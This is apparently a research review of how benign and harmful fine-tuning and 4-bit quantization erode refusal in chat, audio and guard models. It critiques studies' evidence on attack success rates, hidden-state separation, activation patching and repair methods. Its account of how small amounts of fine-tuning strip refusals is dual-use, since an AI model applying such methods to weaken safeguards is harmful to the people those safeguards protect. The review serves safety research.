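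In Kimi-Audio, a model that takes speech as input, fine-tuning on harmless questions weakened refusal far more when the questions resembled harmful requests. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, sorted harmless spoken questions by their distance from harmful prompts. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 4.62% of AdvBench requests read aloud. That rate rose to 87.12% after training on the quarter of the data whose transcripts were closest in meaning to harmful prompts, but only to 5.38% after training on a random quarter.

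The 87% is the highest figure in a rather noisy set of results. On a second benchmark, the same fine-tuned model rose from 14.16% to only 26.30%. Training on a random half of the data lowered the AdvBench figure to 2.88%, but training on a random three quarters raised it to 32.69%. Which kind of similarity mattered also depended on the model. For Qwen2.5-Omni, recordings that sounded like the harmful ones weakened refusal more than recordings with a similar meaning, but for Audio Flamingo 3 the similar-sounding recordings made the model slightly safer.

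### One hundred examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that under harsher training, almost any data is enough to weaken refusal. Careful data selection, which the results above make look promising as a precaution, may therefore offer little protection under such training.

They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each in three versions: as released, with extra safety training on 256 examples, and with extra safety training on about 10,000. They fine-tuned each version on 100 or 5,000 examples from Alpaca. GPT-4o mini judged the answers to harmful requests from HEx-PHI, a benchmark from Qi and colleagues. The first five columns of figures in the table give attack success, and the last three give accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

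| Model | Before | Full, 100 | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 | MMLU before | MMLU, full 100 | MMLU, full 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% | 66.5% | 52.5% | 30.6% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% | 63.1% | 47.2% | 27.6% |
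| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% | 74.0% | 70.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% | 73.7% | 68.7% | 48.5% |

Training on 100 examples for five epochs in batches of 20 updates the weights only 25 times. With full fine-tuning, that was enough to raise attack success from zero to 85.7% in the worst case. Fine-tuning on Dolly gave similar results, as did a version of Llama whose safety training used preferences between answers (66.96% attack success).

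Guo and colleagues stress that refusal collapses while general ability declines only mildly. This holds for Qwen, which lost 3 to 5 points on MMLU, but not for Llama, which lost 14 to 16 and was close to guessing after 5,000 examples. A careful user would be unlikely to deploy a model that had lost this much general knowledge, so the headline figures describe harsh training more than typical training. LoRA on 100 examples barely changed MMLU scores and usually left refusal mostly intact.

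The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, probably explains much of the difference between studies. Guo and colleagues used 0.00005 for full fine-tuning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a tenth of that when they fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the riskiest 1,000 Dolly examples, and attack success reached only 10.73%. The model and the benchmark differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap in results is very large.

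The same difference may explain why the choice of data mattered less here. Guo and colleagues ranked the Alpaca examples using He and colleagues' method and trained Llama on the 100 that conflicted least with safety. Attack success was still 53 to 55%, compared with 63 to 83% for random examples. A second ranking method gave 62 to 71%, which was worse than random for one version of the model. Conflict between particular examples and safety training therefore worsens the damage but isn't necessary for it.

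The measured effect also depends on the benchmark. On StrongREJECT's prompts, the released Llama avoided a harmful answer 44.83% of the time. The version given extra training on 10,000 safety examples did so 90.48% of the time, which fell to 46.99% after benign fine-tuning. On this benchmark, the 100 benign examples returned the model to about its released level, but on HEx-PHI they left it far below that level.

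### Sharpness in the final layers

Guo and colleagues think that the model still detects harmful requests after fine-tuning, but that its last layers no longer turn this detection into a refusal. They call the link between detection and refusal "routing". Their first evidence comes from Fisher information, which they use to measure how sensitive refusal is to small changes in the weights.

The calculation starts with a harmful prompt and a written refusal. For one block of weights, such as the second half of the MLP in one layer, it finds the gradient $g_i$ of the log-probability that the model assigns to that refusal. A large gradient means that a small change to these weights would make the refusal much more or much less likely. The next step combines the gradients from 100 prompts into a matrix $\hat F$ and finds its largest eigenvalue:

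$$\hat F=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top},\qquad \lambda_{\max}=\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(g_i^{\top}v)^2.$$

The second formula is easier to interpret. It gives the direction $v$ in which a small change to the weights affects the refusals most, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the average squared effect per unit of movement in that direction. Guo and colleagues call this value the sharpness. For comparison, they repeated the calculation with science questions and their correct answers.

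Extra safety training reduced the sharpness for refusals roughly 100-fold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 benign examples then reduced it further in the middle layers but increased it in the last few. In the final layer, the sharpness rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science answers.

The loss of refusal itself explains some of this. When a model gives a refusal a probability close to 1, the loss has almost no room to fall, so the gradient is close to zero. If the probability of a one-word refusal falls from 99% to 90%, the gradient at the output grows about tenfold and its square about a hundredfold. Sharpness will therefore be higher in a model that has started to comply than in one that has just learned to refuse, whatever the mechanism. Accuracy on the science questions fell much less than refusal did, so a smaller rise in sharpness is expected there. The location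 of the change is more informative, because a general loss of confidence in refusals doesn't obviously explain why sharpness fell in the middle layers and rose only in the final ones. But the rise came after the fine-tuning, so it can't show that sharp final layers made the model fragile in the first place.

### Reading and replacing hidden states

The second piece of evidence is a readout at every layer, a technique known as the logit lens. It takes the step that turns the last layer's hidden state into scores for the next token and applies it after each earlier layer too, as if the model had stopped there. Guo and colleagues did this at the position just before the reply. At each layer they took the highest score among a set of refusal tokens and subtracted the highest score among a set of compliance tokens:

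$$m_\ell=\max_{t\in\text{refusal}} z_{\ell,t}-\max_{t\in\text{compliance}} z_{\ell,t}.$$

In the safety-trained Llama, this margin became positive near the output, so the model refused. After benign fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, and the margin never became positive.

This is quite good evidence that fine-tuning hadn't erased the tendency to refuse, but it doesn't measure harm separation. All the prompts were harmful, so we can't tell from the readout whether the refusal score would have risen less for a harmless request.

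For the third test, they copied hidden states between the two models, a method called activation patching. They ran the same harmful prompt through both, replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden state at one layer with the safety-trained model's, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. The effect of a patch is the share of the gap between the two models' margins that it closes:

$$\text{effect}(\ell)=\frac{\bar m^{(\ell)}-\bar m^{\text{tuned}}}{\bar m^{\text{safe}}-\bar m^{\text{tuned}}}.$$

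The effect grew with depth, and a patch at the final layer restored 96.9% of the margin. The reverse patch removed refusal from the safety-trained model. Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the change in behaviour.

The 96.9% is weak evidence about where the damage happened. After the final layer, the model only normalises the hidden state and converts it to token scores, from which the margin is calculated. Copying the final hidden state is therefore close to copying the answer, and would restore refusal wherever in the network the damage was. The weaker effect at earlier layers is more informative. A clean hidden state in the middle of the network did not fully restore refusal, which may mean that the later layers had also changed. But the patch covered only one token position, so the later layers could still draw on the fine-tuned model's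 hidden states for the rest of the prompt, and that alone could have weakened the effect.

### How easily refusal comes back

After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, training on 10 safety examples brought attack success back to 0% in both model families. After fine-tuning on 5,000 benign examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Ten examples seem too few to teach a model from scratch which of the many kinds of request in HEx-PHI are harmful, so the model had probably kept most of that knowledge.

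Alternatively, the model may have learned to refuse nearly everything. Guo and colleagues report that scores on MMLU and two other benchmarks barely moved during recovery, with one exception. But such benchmarks usually compare the probabilities of a few listed answers, so a model could keep its score while refusing ordinary requests in conversation. Benign prompts with alarming words would have been a better check for this.

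They also started every reply with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", with no further training. This reduced attack success from 59.60% to 2.12% in Llama with 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.70% to 34.85% in the version with 256. The result fits the idea that the first few words determine much of what follows. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that training on high-risk benign data changed next-token probabilities most at the very beginning of the reply. But a refusal naturally follows an apology whether or not the request is harmful, so the prefix result is weak evidence that the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

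### Whether the model still recognises harm

Zhang and colleagues looked at recognition more directly, using two directions in Llama-3-8B. They derived a harmfulness direction from the last-token hidden states of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and a compliance direction from the average hidden states of replies that complied with a harmful request and of replies that refused it. In the middle layers the two directions were nearly at right angles, which agrees with the split Zhao and colleagues found between harmfulness and refusal.

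Zhang and colleagues then ran a separate set of harmful requests through the model before and after benign fine-tuning. From the middle layers onwards, the hidden states moved a long way towards compliance and only slightly along the harmfulness direction. Harmful and harmless prompts formed clearly separate groups before and after fine-tuning when plotted along the two main dimensions of variation. They conclude that benign fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harm intact and makes it more compliant in general.

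The conclusion is plausible, and it would explain why open-ended questions with helpful answers do so much damage. But the evidence is thin. It covers one model and relies on plots, with no AUROC or held-out test. The small shift along the harmfulness direction was towards the harmless side, so recognition may have weakened a little. A clear gap between two groups of prompts on a plot could reflect vocabulary and style as easily as harm. "In general" is also too broad, because the measurement used only harmful requests.

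Roh and colleagues draw the same conclusion about speech models, on different grounds. These models have a separate audio encoder, which converts sound into vectors for the language model. Fine-tuning leaves the encoder untouched, so the language model receives the same input as before, but its own hidden states may no longer separate harmful from harmless requests. A better argument is that harmful answers on AdvBench fell to nearly zero when a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, told the fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests. The models could therefore still distinguish which requests to refuse, unless the instruction made them refuse everything. They add that in text models, fine-tuning overwrites recognition of harmful requests as well as refusal. That contradicts Zhang and colleagues, although some experiments on text models do find that the separation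 shrinks.

Lee and colleagues made the most careful measurements, but they fine-tuned on harmful data. Their results show what can survive this harsher kind of fine-tuning, while the effect of benign fine-tuning remains unclear. All six chat models almost stopped refusing, yet the frozen probes described earlier kept an AUROC of at least 0.750 in each one. The old thresholds mostly failed.

Hidden states can change even when an AUROC of this kind is high. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), harmful fine-tuning rotated the harmfulness-related directions by 54.4 degrees on average, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.58 with the originals. The rotation in the earlier worked example was slightly larger, and a frozen probe still had an AUROC of 0.92 there.

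The separation may outlast refusal because most of it seems to come from pretraining. Lee and colleagues gave each of three base models the same tokens as the chat model built from it and trained a new probe on each base model. The base models scored 0.907 to 0.944 and the chat models 0.946 to 0.976. At any given layer, the chat model led by only 0.026 to 0.043, and some of that lead may come from parts of chat training unrelated to safety.

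## Fine-tuning that erodes the separation itself

Two papers from 2026 report that fine-tuning shrinks the difference between a model's internal representations of harmful and benign requests, and that restoring or protecting this difference protects refusal. If they are right, a fall in harm separation would be a fairly direct warning that a build has become unsafe.

### Three guard models

Hossain and colleagues studied how fine-tuning affects guard models, which screen requests before they reach a chat model. A company that fine-tunes its chat model on medical or legal text may fine-tune the guard on similar text. The researchers trained LlamaGuard-3-8B, WildGuard (7 billion parameters) and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0-2B on 2,000 random Alpaca examples each. The training was fairly light, with three passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00002. They used QLoRA, a variant of LoRA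 that compresses the original weights to 4 bits and trains a small set of added weights.

They tracked the separation with the 32-direction safety subspace described earlier, which they extracted from the original guard at several layers and then held fixed. Before the singular value decomposition, they added 32 copies of the difference between the class means, each multiplied by five, to the data from 80 prompts. Together, the copies have the same effect as one row about 28 times as long as the difference ($\sqrt{32\times 5^2}\approx 28$), so the first direction is almost exactly the direction of that difference.

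Fine-tuning moved hidden states within this subspace only a little halfway through the network, but much more from about 65% of its depth onwards. The table gives the results at the final layer. A keyword search sorted the replies to 20 harmful prompts, and "ambiguous" replies matched neither refusal nor compliance keywords. The penalty is the proposed remedy.

| Guard model | Version | Refused | Complied | Ambiguous | Class distance | Fisher score | CKA |
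|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | Original | 85% | 0% | 15% | 12.19 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | With penalty | 75% | 5% | 20% | 11.36 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | Original | 5% | 5% | 90% | 12.34 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| | Fine-tuned | 15% | 10% | 75% | 9.97 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| | With penalty | 25% | 10% | 65% | 11.25 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard | Original | 35% | 0% | 65% | 11.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
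| | Fine-tuned | 5% | 5% | 90% | 7.94 | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| | With penalty | 20% | 0% | 80% | 8.64 | 1.08 | 0.86 |

After fine-tuning, Granite Guardian went from 17 refusals in 20 to none, and its internal representations of harmful and benign prompts became indistinguishable. Hossain and colleagues explain this with a "specialization hypothesis": a guard model represents the distinction between harmful and benign along only a few directions, which is efficient but easy to overwrite. As evidence, they report that 77% of the change in Granite's hidden states was within the safety subspace, compared with 65% for WildGuard and 51% for LlamaGuard. However, they did not measure how concentrated the distinction was before fine-tuning, so they infer the cause from the size of the damage.

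The zeros are also suspicious. The class distance fell from 12.19 to 0.00, a loss of more than 99.9%, and CKA is also zero. The simplest way to get both results is for the model to produce the same hidden state for every prompt, which would make it start every reply in the same way. It is hard to see how about 190 small updates to a low-rank addition could do that, when the same recipe reduced the class distance by only 19% in LlamaGuard and 28% in WildGuard.

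A numerical fault would explain the reported results better. If the fine-tuned model's calculations overflowed and the software replaced the results with zeros, class distance, Fisher score and CKA would all be zero, as would cosine similarity with the original (also reported as 0.00), while the measured drift would stay large, as reported. Training may still have broken the model, but it would then have lost the ability to tell any two prompts apart, not just harmful from harmless ones.

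The unmodified LlamaGuard gave ambiguous replies 18 times in 20, so these replies don't establish collapse, though Hossain and colleagues treat them as a sign of it. A guard normally replies with a label such as "unsafe", which a search for refusal phrases can easily miss. The results don't include the share of harmful prompts that each guard labels correctly, which would be more useful.

The evidence of a partial loss is more believable for the other two guards. The classes moved closer together in both, but LlamaGuard's refusals rose from 1 to 3 in 20, while WildGuard's fell from 7 to 1 in 20. WildGuard was also given a larger behavioural test, with prompts from four benchmarks and LlamaGuard-3 as the judge, and its attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. WildGuard is therefore the study's best evidence that lost separation and worse behaviour occur together.

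### Holding the safety subspace in place

The proposed remedy adds a penalty to the training loss whenever hidden states move within the safety subspace:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathbb E_x\sum_{\ell}\big\lVert w_\ell\odot U_\ell\,\big(h_\ell(x)-h_{0,\ell}(x)\big)\big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $h_{0,\ell}$ is the original guard's hidden state at layer $\ell$, $U_\ell$ is the subspace, and $w_\ell$ gives each direction its own weight. Hossain and colleagues call these weights Fisher information, but they calculate them as the average squared size of the hidden states along each direction, without using gradients. The strength $\lambda$ is meant to rise when the penalty and the task pull the model's parameters in opposite directions. But each adjustment changes it by at most 2.5%, and with one adjustment every 20 updates, it could grow by only about a quarter over the whole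 run.

With the penalty, Granite Guardian refused 15 of the 20 prompts. WildGuard refused only 4, but its attack success rate fell to 3.6%, below the original model's. Hossain and colleagues describe this as recovery, but the penalty acts during fine-tuning, so it prevents damage rather than repairing it. Some of the geometric improvement is also to be expected, because the penalty pulls the hidden states of the 80 probe prompts towards their original positions and CKA is then measured on 64 prompts from the same set. If Granite's collapse was a numerical fault, the penalty may simply have kept the calculations from overflowing.

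### Q-realign

Better evidence for erosion comes from chat models. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca with LoRA, replacing between 0 and 20% of the data with harmful examples. At each layer they measured "spatial separability", the Fisher score with a slightly different denominator. They averaged the hidden states over all tokens instead of using only the last token's.

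For their other measure, semantic separability, they decode the hidden states at an intermediate layer directly into text, much as the logit lens does. The score is the share of malicious prompts for which that text contained a refusal phrase.

In the original model, spatial separability was high in the middle and later layers. Decoding from about layer 20 of 32 onward produced refusals to nearly every malicious prompt, even without the remaining layers. Fine-tuning lowered both spatial separability and the decoded refusal rate across most layers, and more harmful data lowered spatial separability further. With 5% harmful data, the decoded refusal rate stayed below 20% even at layer 30, and the full model gave harmful answers to 40.38% of AdvBench prompts. With 20% harmful data, it gave harmful answers to 50.96%.

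Tan and colleagues then tried to restore the separation while quantizing the fine-tuned model. Before fine-tuning, they trained a probe at each layer of the original model to distinguish 500 harmful prompts from 500 benign ones. Afterwards, they compressed the fine-tuned model's weights and hidden states to 8 bits. The method they built on has settings that can be learned, such as how far to rescale each channel and where to clip extreme weights. They chose these settings, layer by layer, to minimise

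$$(1-y)\,\lVert Wh-\hat W\hat h\rVert^2+y\,\lambda\log\!\left(1+e^{-(w^{\top}\hat h+b)}\right),$$

where $y$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one, hats mark quantized values, and $w$ and $b$ are the frozen probe's weights and offset. For benign prompts, the loss rewards keeping the layer's output unchanged. For harmful ones, it rewards moving the hidden state further onto the harmful side of the original boundary. The procedure used 150 harmful and 50 benign prompts and no examples of refusals.

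The method reduced harmful answers from 40.38% to 7.88% in the model trained with 5% harmful data, and from 50.96% to 10.97% in the one trained with 20%. Average accuracy on MMLU barely changed, from 47.88% to 47.19%. In models trained with 10% harmful data, harmful answers fell from 67.11% to 4.02% for Gemma 2 9B and from 60.38% to 5.78% for Qwen2.5-7B. Spatial separability and the refusals decoded from intermediate layers both rose again.

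There is serious evidence that fine-tuning erodes the separation itself. The separation shrank as the harmful data and the harmful answers increased, and a repair aimed at the hidden states restored refusal in three model families without using any example refusals. If fine-tuning had damaged only the last step between recognizing harm and refusing, it is not obvious why moving harmful prompts back across an old boundary would help so much.

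### Whether the repair identifies the cause

Tan and colleagues conjecture that lost separation causes the loss of safety, but their repair, Q-realign, can't confirm it. Zhao and colleagues showed that adding a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction to an unmodified chat model, which has lost no separation, makes it refuse even harmless requests. Q-realign does something similar through the quantization settings. It pushes harmful prompts along a line that probably overlaps with the refusal direction, particularly in the later layers, so it could restore refusal whatever had weakened it.

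Separation could also fall because the model has stopped refusing. Near the end of the network, the hidden state largely encodes the next word. A model that refuses harmful requests starts its replies to harmful and harmless requests with very different words, which pushes their hidden states apart. When the model starts to answer both, that part of the difference disappears, even if the model still represents harm internally.

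Protecting refusal during fine-tuning also seems to protect the separation. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* describes SafeHold, a method that preserves the original model's preferences between responses and reinforces refusals during harmful fine-tuning. SafeHold does not optimise the angles of the harmfulness directions, but it reduced their average rotation from 54.4 to 20.4 degrees. It also recovered 63 to 83% of the lost probability that a reply would open with a refusal. Since protecting the separation also helps refusal, each may cause the other, or any method that keeps the model close to its original state may preserve both. The same two explanations are possible for *RefusalGuard*, which preserves the geometry of refusal during fine-tuning and keeps more refusals than ordinary LoRA.

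A result in the Q-realign paper counts against lost separation as the main cause of harmful answers after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Alpaca alone, the harmful and benign groups moved closer and partly overlapped in plots, but the model gave harmful answers to only 3.07% of the test prompts. Refusal can evidently stay almost intact when some of the separation is lost.

Lee and colleagues repeated their harmful fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B with the first 18 of its 32 layers frozen. The hidden states in those layers did not change, so any separation they contained remained intact. The model's refusal rate still fell from at least 92% to at most 1%. Harmful fine-tuning can therefore suppress refusals without eroding the separation in the first half of the network, though it may have erased the separation in later layers.

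Tan and colleagues report Q-realign's effect on harmful answers and benchmark accuracy, but not how often the repaired model refuses benign requests that sound alarming. The benign term in the loss should limit refusals of ordinary prompts. The paper does show that a low harmful score can be misleading. With weights and hidden states both at 4 bits, the score fell to 2.88%, but MMLU accuracy fell to 28.36%, close to guessing, and the answers were less coherent.

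### Why the studies disagree

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, reports results that fall between the two camps. Duan trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged after several kinds of update, including LoRA and QLoRA. Duan's figures imply that about half of the probes for harmful requests lost at least 0.05 AUROC after fine-tuning, but only about 6% fell below 0.70.

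| Study | Models | Fine-tuning | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Three guard models | QLoRA, benign data | Class distance, final layer | 19% and 28% lower, and zero in Granite |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | LoRA, 0 to 20% harmful data | Distance relative to scatter, averaged over tokens | Lower at most layers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Benign data | Plots of last-token states | Groups still distinct |
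| Lee and colleagues | Six chat models | LoRA, 100 harmful examples | Frozen-probe AUROC | 0.750 to 0.995 |
| Duan | Two chat models | LoRA and QLoRA, several tasks | Frozen-probe AUROC | At least 0.05 lower in about half of harmfulness probes |

Much of the disagreement is probably about the size of the change. Hossain and colleagues and Tan and colleagues measured how far apart the classes are, while AUROC mainly measures whether they are still in the right order. Researchers using different measures could therefore accurately report either substantial erosion or excellent survival on the same build. A 28% loss, as in WildGuard, would reduce the separation in the earlier worked example from 4 standard deviations to 2.9, but AUROC only from 0.998 to about 0.98.

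Tan and colleagues found that harmful prompts became more spread out after fine-tuning. Like the Fisher score, their measure can fall because of unrelated spread, such as in topic or length, even if harmful and benign prompts are as easy to tell apart as before. Their plots show some overlap, but a plot of the two largest directions of variation can miss a difference that lies in a smaller one. The same caution applies to the clean gaps in Zhang and colleagues' plots.

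Duan found that probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of the lost performance, so in that study the information had mostly moved. Such a move doesn't explain the erosion that Hossain and colleagues and Tan and colleagues found, because they recalculated the class means on each fine-tuned model, and a simple rotation would leave the distances between those means unchanged. Oddly, the studies that used the stricter frozen test, which applies measurements fitted on the original model to the updated one, are the ones that reported that the separation survived.

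**Decoding from intermediate layers.** Tan and colleagues use the decoded refusal rate to measure whether the model distinguishes harmful from benign requests, but they calculate it only from malicious prompts, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The decoded text also shows only the highest-scoring words. Guo and colleagues found that the refusal signal can remain after fine-tuning but be outweighed by compliance, which would look like a complete loss of refusal in the decoded text. The two results are therefore compatible, and the decoding measures readiness to refuse much more than recognition of harm. The keyword list is also fairly loose, counting "illegal" and "creativity" as signs of refusal.

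A guard model's output is its judgement of harm, so at the final layer, recognising harm and acting on it are almost the same thing. Fine-tuning on Alpaca trains the guard to follow instructions instead of producing labels. That change would be expected to reduce final-layer separation even if the middle layers still distinguish harmful prompts, and the small drift halfway through the network is consistent with this. In a chat model, there can be a larger gap between recognising harm and acting on it.

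Whether a model's safety survives fine-tuning may depend as much on how the model was made safe as on what kind of model it is. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning on 400 benign conversations left the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct's StrongREJECT score at 0.12. The same fine-tuning raised the scores of two models whose safety came from probe-guided training from 0.09 to 0.83 and from 0.08 to 0.91. If narrow training of this kind is easier to undo, guard models could plausibly be more fragile too.

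**Training strength.** Harsher training doesn't seem to explain the erosion, because the studies that found it seem to have used the gentler recipes. Lee and colleagues trained on entirely harmful data at ten times the learning rate of Hossain and colleagues, and their probes still worked reasonably well. Both erosion studies used forms of LoRA, which did far less harm to refusal than full fine-tuning in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. QLoRA may be a partial exception, since it lowered the median AUROC across all four types of probe by 0.057 in Duan's tests, compared with 0.037 for LoRA. The important missing case is full fine-tuning on benign data, because the readout that Guo and colleagues used didn't measure separation.

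Fine-tuning probably reduces harm separation somewhat in many models, but the evidence that it erases the separation comes largely from Granite Guardian, where a measurement fault is at least as likely an explanation. Partial erosion still complicates a release test. In the Q-realign model trained only on Alpaca, separation fell but refusal held. In the partly frozen Llama, half the network would pass the test perfectly even though the model no longer refuses.

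### An experiment that could tell the explanations apart

LlamaGuard-3-8B and the chat model Llama-3.1-8B share the same pretrained base, so comparing them would hold size and architecture constant. A researcher could fine-tune both on the same benign examples, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, and adjust the strength until each model's behaviour had worsened by a similar amount. The researcher would then use frozen and refitted probes to measure the separation at the end of the request and again just before the reply, on harmful and benign prompts matched for wording.

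That would show where the separation falls, but finding the cause needs an intervention on the harmfulness direction alone. Let $\hat r$ be that direction in the reference model, with any component along the refusal direction removed. For each prompt, the researcher replaces the build's position along $\hat r$ with the reference model's position for the same prompt:

$$h'=h+\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}(h_0-h).$$

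Unlike Q-realign, this repair treats harmful and benign prompts in the same way and doesn't push either class past its original position. If lost separation caused the failure, the repaired build should refuse harmful requests again and keep answering benign ones. Reducing the reference model's separation to the build's level should also make it comply about as often as the build does. If the failure instead comes from the link between recognizing harm and refusing, neither change should have much effect. Adding a random direction of the same size would be a control, and testing on alarming but harmless prompts would show whether the repair simply makes the model refuse more.

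Lee and colleagues ran a broader version of this test after harmful fine-tuning. They copied the clean model's entire hidden state into the damaged Llama at one layer, for every token of the prompt and the reply. Copying at layer 12 restored at most 5% of refusals, but copying at layer 15 brought the refusal rate to between 77 and 91%, even though the later layers kept their damaged weights. Copying the clean state from a benign prompt restored almost no refusals. Restoring only the refusal direction also had little effect, so the damage in this model seems to extend beyond that direction. The harmfulness direction still needs the same test, preferably in a model fine-tuned only on benign data.

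## How quantization changes refusal

Quantization changes nearly every weight in a model to save memory, and users expect the model's behaviour to stay the same. Researchers disagree about whether refusals survive it. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) lists audits in which quantization weakened safety and others in which moderate quantization made models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. In the paper's own tests, safety declined most in languages other than English. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) investigates why the audit results differ, using three small chat models and English prompts.

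### Rounding weights to 4 bits

To round weights to 4 bits, the software splits each weight matrix into small groups and gives each group its own 16 evenly spaced values. For each group it stores the smallest weight $w_{\min}$ and the step $s$ between values, and for each weight a whole number $q$ from 0 to 15:

$$s=\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{15},\qquad q=\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w-w_{\min}}{s}\right),\qquad \hat w=w_{\min}+s\,q.$$

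Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45. The step is 0.05, so a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10 and one of 0.234 becomes 0.25. No weight moves by more than 0.025. If the largest weight were 1.20 instead, the step would double to 0.10, and the largest possible error for every other weight in the group would double to 0.05.

Smaller groups limit this kind of damage but take more space. With 4-bit weights, storing a 16-bit step and a 16-bit minimum for each group of 64 adds half a bit per weight, for a total of 4.5 bits. With groups of 32, the total is 5 bits. An 8-bit weight can take 256 values, so its steps are 17 times finer than those of a 4-bit weight over the same range.

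This method is called round-to-nearest. It treats all weights alike, although an error matters more in a weight that multiplies large inputs. *AWQ* (2023) introduced a way to protect such weights, by multiplying them by some factor before rounding and dividing the result by the same factor afterwards. In the example, doubling 0.12 gives 0.24, which rounds to 0.25 and halves to 0.125. The error falls from 0.02 to 0.005. AWQ uses the factors that change each layer's output on sample text least, a search that *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

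$$\min_{\alpha}\ \big\lVert WX-Q(WD_\alpha)\,D_\alpha^{-1}X\big\rVert^2,$$

where $X$ holds the layer's inputs on the sample text, $Q$ is the rounding and $D_\alpha$ holds the factors.

GPTQ, another method, rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for each error. If two weights always multiply similar inputs and the first loses 0.02 in rounding, GPTQ adds about 0.02 to the second before rounding it.

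The k-quant formats belong to llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes how they divide weights into super-blocks of 256 and then into smaller groups. In the Q4_K format, documented in Modular's *block_Q4_K*, each group has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum, and each super-block has a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit minimum. The total is 4.5 bits per weight, even though each group holds only 32 weights. According to *Mind the Gap* (2025), the software searches for each group's best scale and minimum, counting errors in some weights more heavily than in others. Q4_K_M, a widely used variant, keeps some matrices at higher precision and came to 5.00 bits per weight in Kaya's builds.

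Unlike these methods, Q-realign is designed specifically to preserve refusals. It selects its rounding settings partly to push harmful prompts across an old boundary.

### Why a small error can change a whole reply

In the two models that Kaya studied most closely, round-to-nearest changed a typical weight matrix by about 9% of its overall size. Most replies can absorb that, but some are close calls. Let $m$ be the score of the likeliest refusing word at the start of a reply minus the score of the likeliest complying word, so the model refuses when $m$ is positive. If rounding adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to this margin, the choice flips with probability

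$$P(\text{flip})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, a refusal with a margin of 0.3 has a 27% chance of flipping. With a margin of 2, the chance is about 3 in 100,000. A flip changes one token, and later tokens depend on it, so the rest of the reply can be quite different.

The best evidence that quantization mostly flips close decisions comes from models whose task doesn't involve refusal. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied reward models, which score competing answers, under 30 combinations of model and quantization method. Between 88.9% and 100% of the flips, in which quantization reversed the model's preference, came from comparisons whose original margin was less than $2\sigma$. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) studied decision models. For one of them, the questions on which the original model was less than 70% confident made up 16.3%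 of the set but accounted for 90% of the flips under Q4_K_M.

The noise formula can underpredict flips. *The Vulnerability Window* found that it predicted 23.6% flips for one model acting as a judge, but the model flipped 37.6% of its decisions. Kaya cites a study by Razan and Shivam in which random noise also underpredicted flips between refusing and complying, though the refusals that turned into compliance were, as expected, the weakest ones.

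Rounding may also change margins systematically. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) summarises a proposal by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama that an original margin $m$ becomes roughly $cm+b$, with $c$ usually below 1. Shrinking every margin moves replies closer to the boundary, but only $b$ or noise can move them across it. The offset $b$ shifts all replies in the same direction, so it changes the refusal rate. Noise flips replies in both directions and can leave the rate unchanged, unless nearly all the prompts start on one side.

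### Label churn and the 8-bit null

Kaya's design separates these two effects. Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and the main 4-bit builds used round-to-nearest quantization with groups of 64. Each quantized build and its original answered the same prompts in two settings, always choosing the highest-scoring token.

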